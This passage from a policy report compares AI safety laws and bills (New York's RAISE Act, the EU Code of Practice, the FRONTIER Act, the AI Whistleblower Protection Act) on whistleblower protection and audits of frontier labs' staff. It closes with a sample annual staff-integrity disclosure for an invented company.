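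New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, creates an oversight office that can make rules inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, as in California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

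The final RAISE Act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the new office. A lab employee could presumably do so too, though the act would not protect her job. New York's general whistleblower law might, because it covers reports of danger to the public as well as illegal conduct.

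In the European Union, companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to protect against insider threats, including by running background checks on people who could reach unreleased model weights, and to describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture are close to the evidence outsiders need. They include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a policy of not retaliating against workers who take concerns to the authorities. But signatories don't have to adopt every example or publish the survey results. Since November 2025, staff have also been able to send anonymous tips to the AI Office through an encrypted channel.

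### Bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors much better access. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and give it timely access to records, systems and personnel. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on its findings. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23 with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

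The auditor would have to report any material departures from the lab's safety framework and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. Those controls could include hiring and vetting, though the bill doesn't mention them. The lab could restrict note-taking and copying. For the largest developers, a separate government-licensed verifier would assess whether the safety measures are adequate and would have to disclose any serious limits on its access. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

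The bill leaves open whether auditors could interview staff without a manager present. It has no whistleblower protections, and it would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Staff protections are not among those subjects, so California's might survive, but courts would have to decide.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal because it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even where no law forbids the conduct. Federal whistleblower law for government employees has used that standard for decades. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense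 bill. These writers all favor stronger protection, and Koch helps AI whistleblowers, but readers can easily check their comparison of the legal thresholds.

| Rule | Protection for staff who report | Independent check on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, mainly for staff in safety jobs | No required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not in the act itself | No required audit |
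| EU Code of Practice | Signatories commit to a healthy risk culture | AI Office can request information |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | Yearly audit with access to staff |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, including for dangers that are not illegal | None |

No row in the table combines strong whistleblower protection with an audit. Outsiders need both to check a lab's claims about its staff, because auditors depend on employees who can speak freely, and whistleblowers need someone competent to investigate what they report.

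OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, calls for yearly independent audits of internal controls, insider-threat protections for model weights, and protection for employees who report credible concerns to regulators. It also calls for federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. If Congress overrides the state laws without matching California's protections, lab staff could have fewer rights than they do now.

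### Candidates' privacy and the lab's legal risk

Most of the useful evidence about a lab's staff concerns groups, so outsiders rarely need to see individual scores. An auditor can check a validation study with names replaced by codes. Totals can still identify people when groups are small. If a lab reports that one of the six people who can copy its model weights failed a repeat check, colleagues will soon work out who. A sensible rule is to publish no figure about a group of fewer than ten and to give the exact numbers to the regulator in confidence. The FRONTIER Act would help by exempting the verifiers' reports from public-records requests.

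California gives job applicants rights beyond those in its law on background checks. Its consumer privacy law lets them ask large companies for the personal information held about them, so a lab should assume that a candidate may one day read the notes from her interview. US disability law treats a psychological test that can diagnose a mental disorder as a medical examination, which employers may not give before making a job offer. A lab that copied the psychological screening at nuclear plants would have to do it after the offer, if at all.

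Written evidence can also hurt the lab. A validation report might show that the hiring method rejects one group more often, and a plaintiff could use the report in court. If a lab hired someone despite a poor interview score and that person later stole a model, the record would support a claim of negligent hiring. A public statement that the staff are exceptionally honest could mislead investors if the lab knew otherwise. Lawyers may therefore advise a lab to write down as little as possible, which would leave outsiders with little to check.

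Labs can probably limit their legal risk by making modest claims and supporting them. A lab that reports a weak correlation with its margin of error is much harder to sue for deception than one that advertises its integrity. Having no records is risky too, because a lab that faces a discrimination claim will need evidence that its method is valid. Congress could make it less risky to share a validation study with regulators by barring plaintiffs from using one that a lab provided in good faith. That would take useful evidence away from rejected applicants, so any such protection should cover only the study's conclusions, not the hiring decisions.

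### A model disclosure

A lab could publish a disclosure like the following once a year. The figures are for an invented company with 2,000 employees. The disclosure would be credible partly because several of the figures are unflattering.

| Subject | What the lab publishes |
|---|---|
| People covered | 180 people hold sensitive jobs. Of these, 60 can reach model weights and 120 run, review or approve safety tests. The count includes executives and contractors. |
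| Method | Two interviewers ask every candidate the same six questions and score each answer separately. The lab then calls two former colleagues, one of whom the candidate did not choose. |
| Coverage | The lab has screened 171 of the 180. The other nine, including two founders, joined before the method existed. The board will assess them by June. |
| Effect on hiring | The lab hired 64 people for these jobs this year. Five had scores below the passing mark, and a named executive approved each exception. The lab rejected seven people who met its technical standard. |
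| Validity | Among 212 hires, interview scores correlate at .11 with the share of each person's test results that held up on a rerun. The data fit true values from −.03 to .24, so they do not yet show that the interview works. The lab gave its auditor the analysis plan in advance. |
| Accuracy of tests | An outside reviewer reran 140 evaluations chosen at random. Three results differed materially from the lab's records. |
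| Planted cases | The auditor planted 40 failures. Staff reported 37. |
| Internal reports | Staff filed 31 safety concerns. The lab changed something in response to 22, found no problem in 6, and has had 3 open for more than 60 days. |
| Staff survey | An outside firm surveyed all 180 people, and 78% replied. Of those, 81% said they would report a failed test over their manager's objection. |
| Whom staff may tell | Any employee may speak privately to the auditor, the board's safety committee or a regulator. No contract, including those for people who leave, restricts this. |
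| Auditor's access | The auditor chose 20 employees at random and interviewed them alone. The lab refused one request, for records of a security investigation still in progress. |
| Limits | This evidence cannot show that nobody on the staff would steal or misuse a model. The lab therefore requires two people to approve any copying of model weights, and the auditor tested that control in March. |
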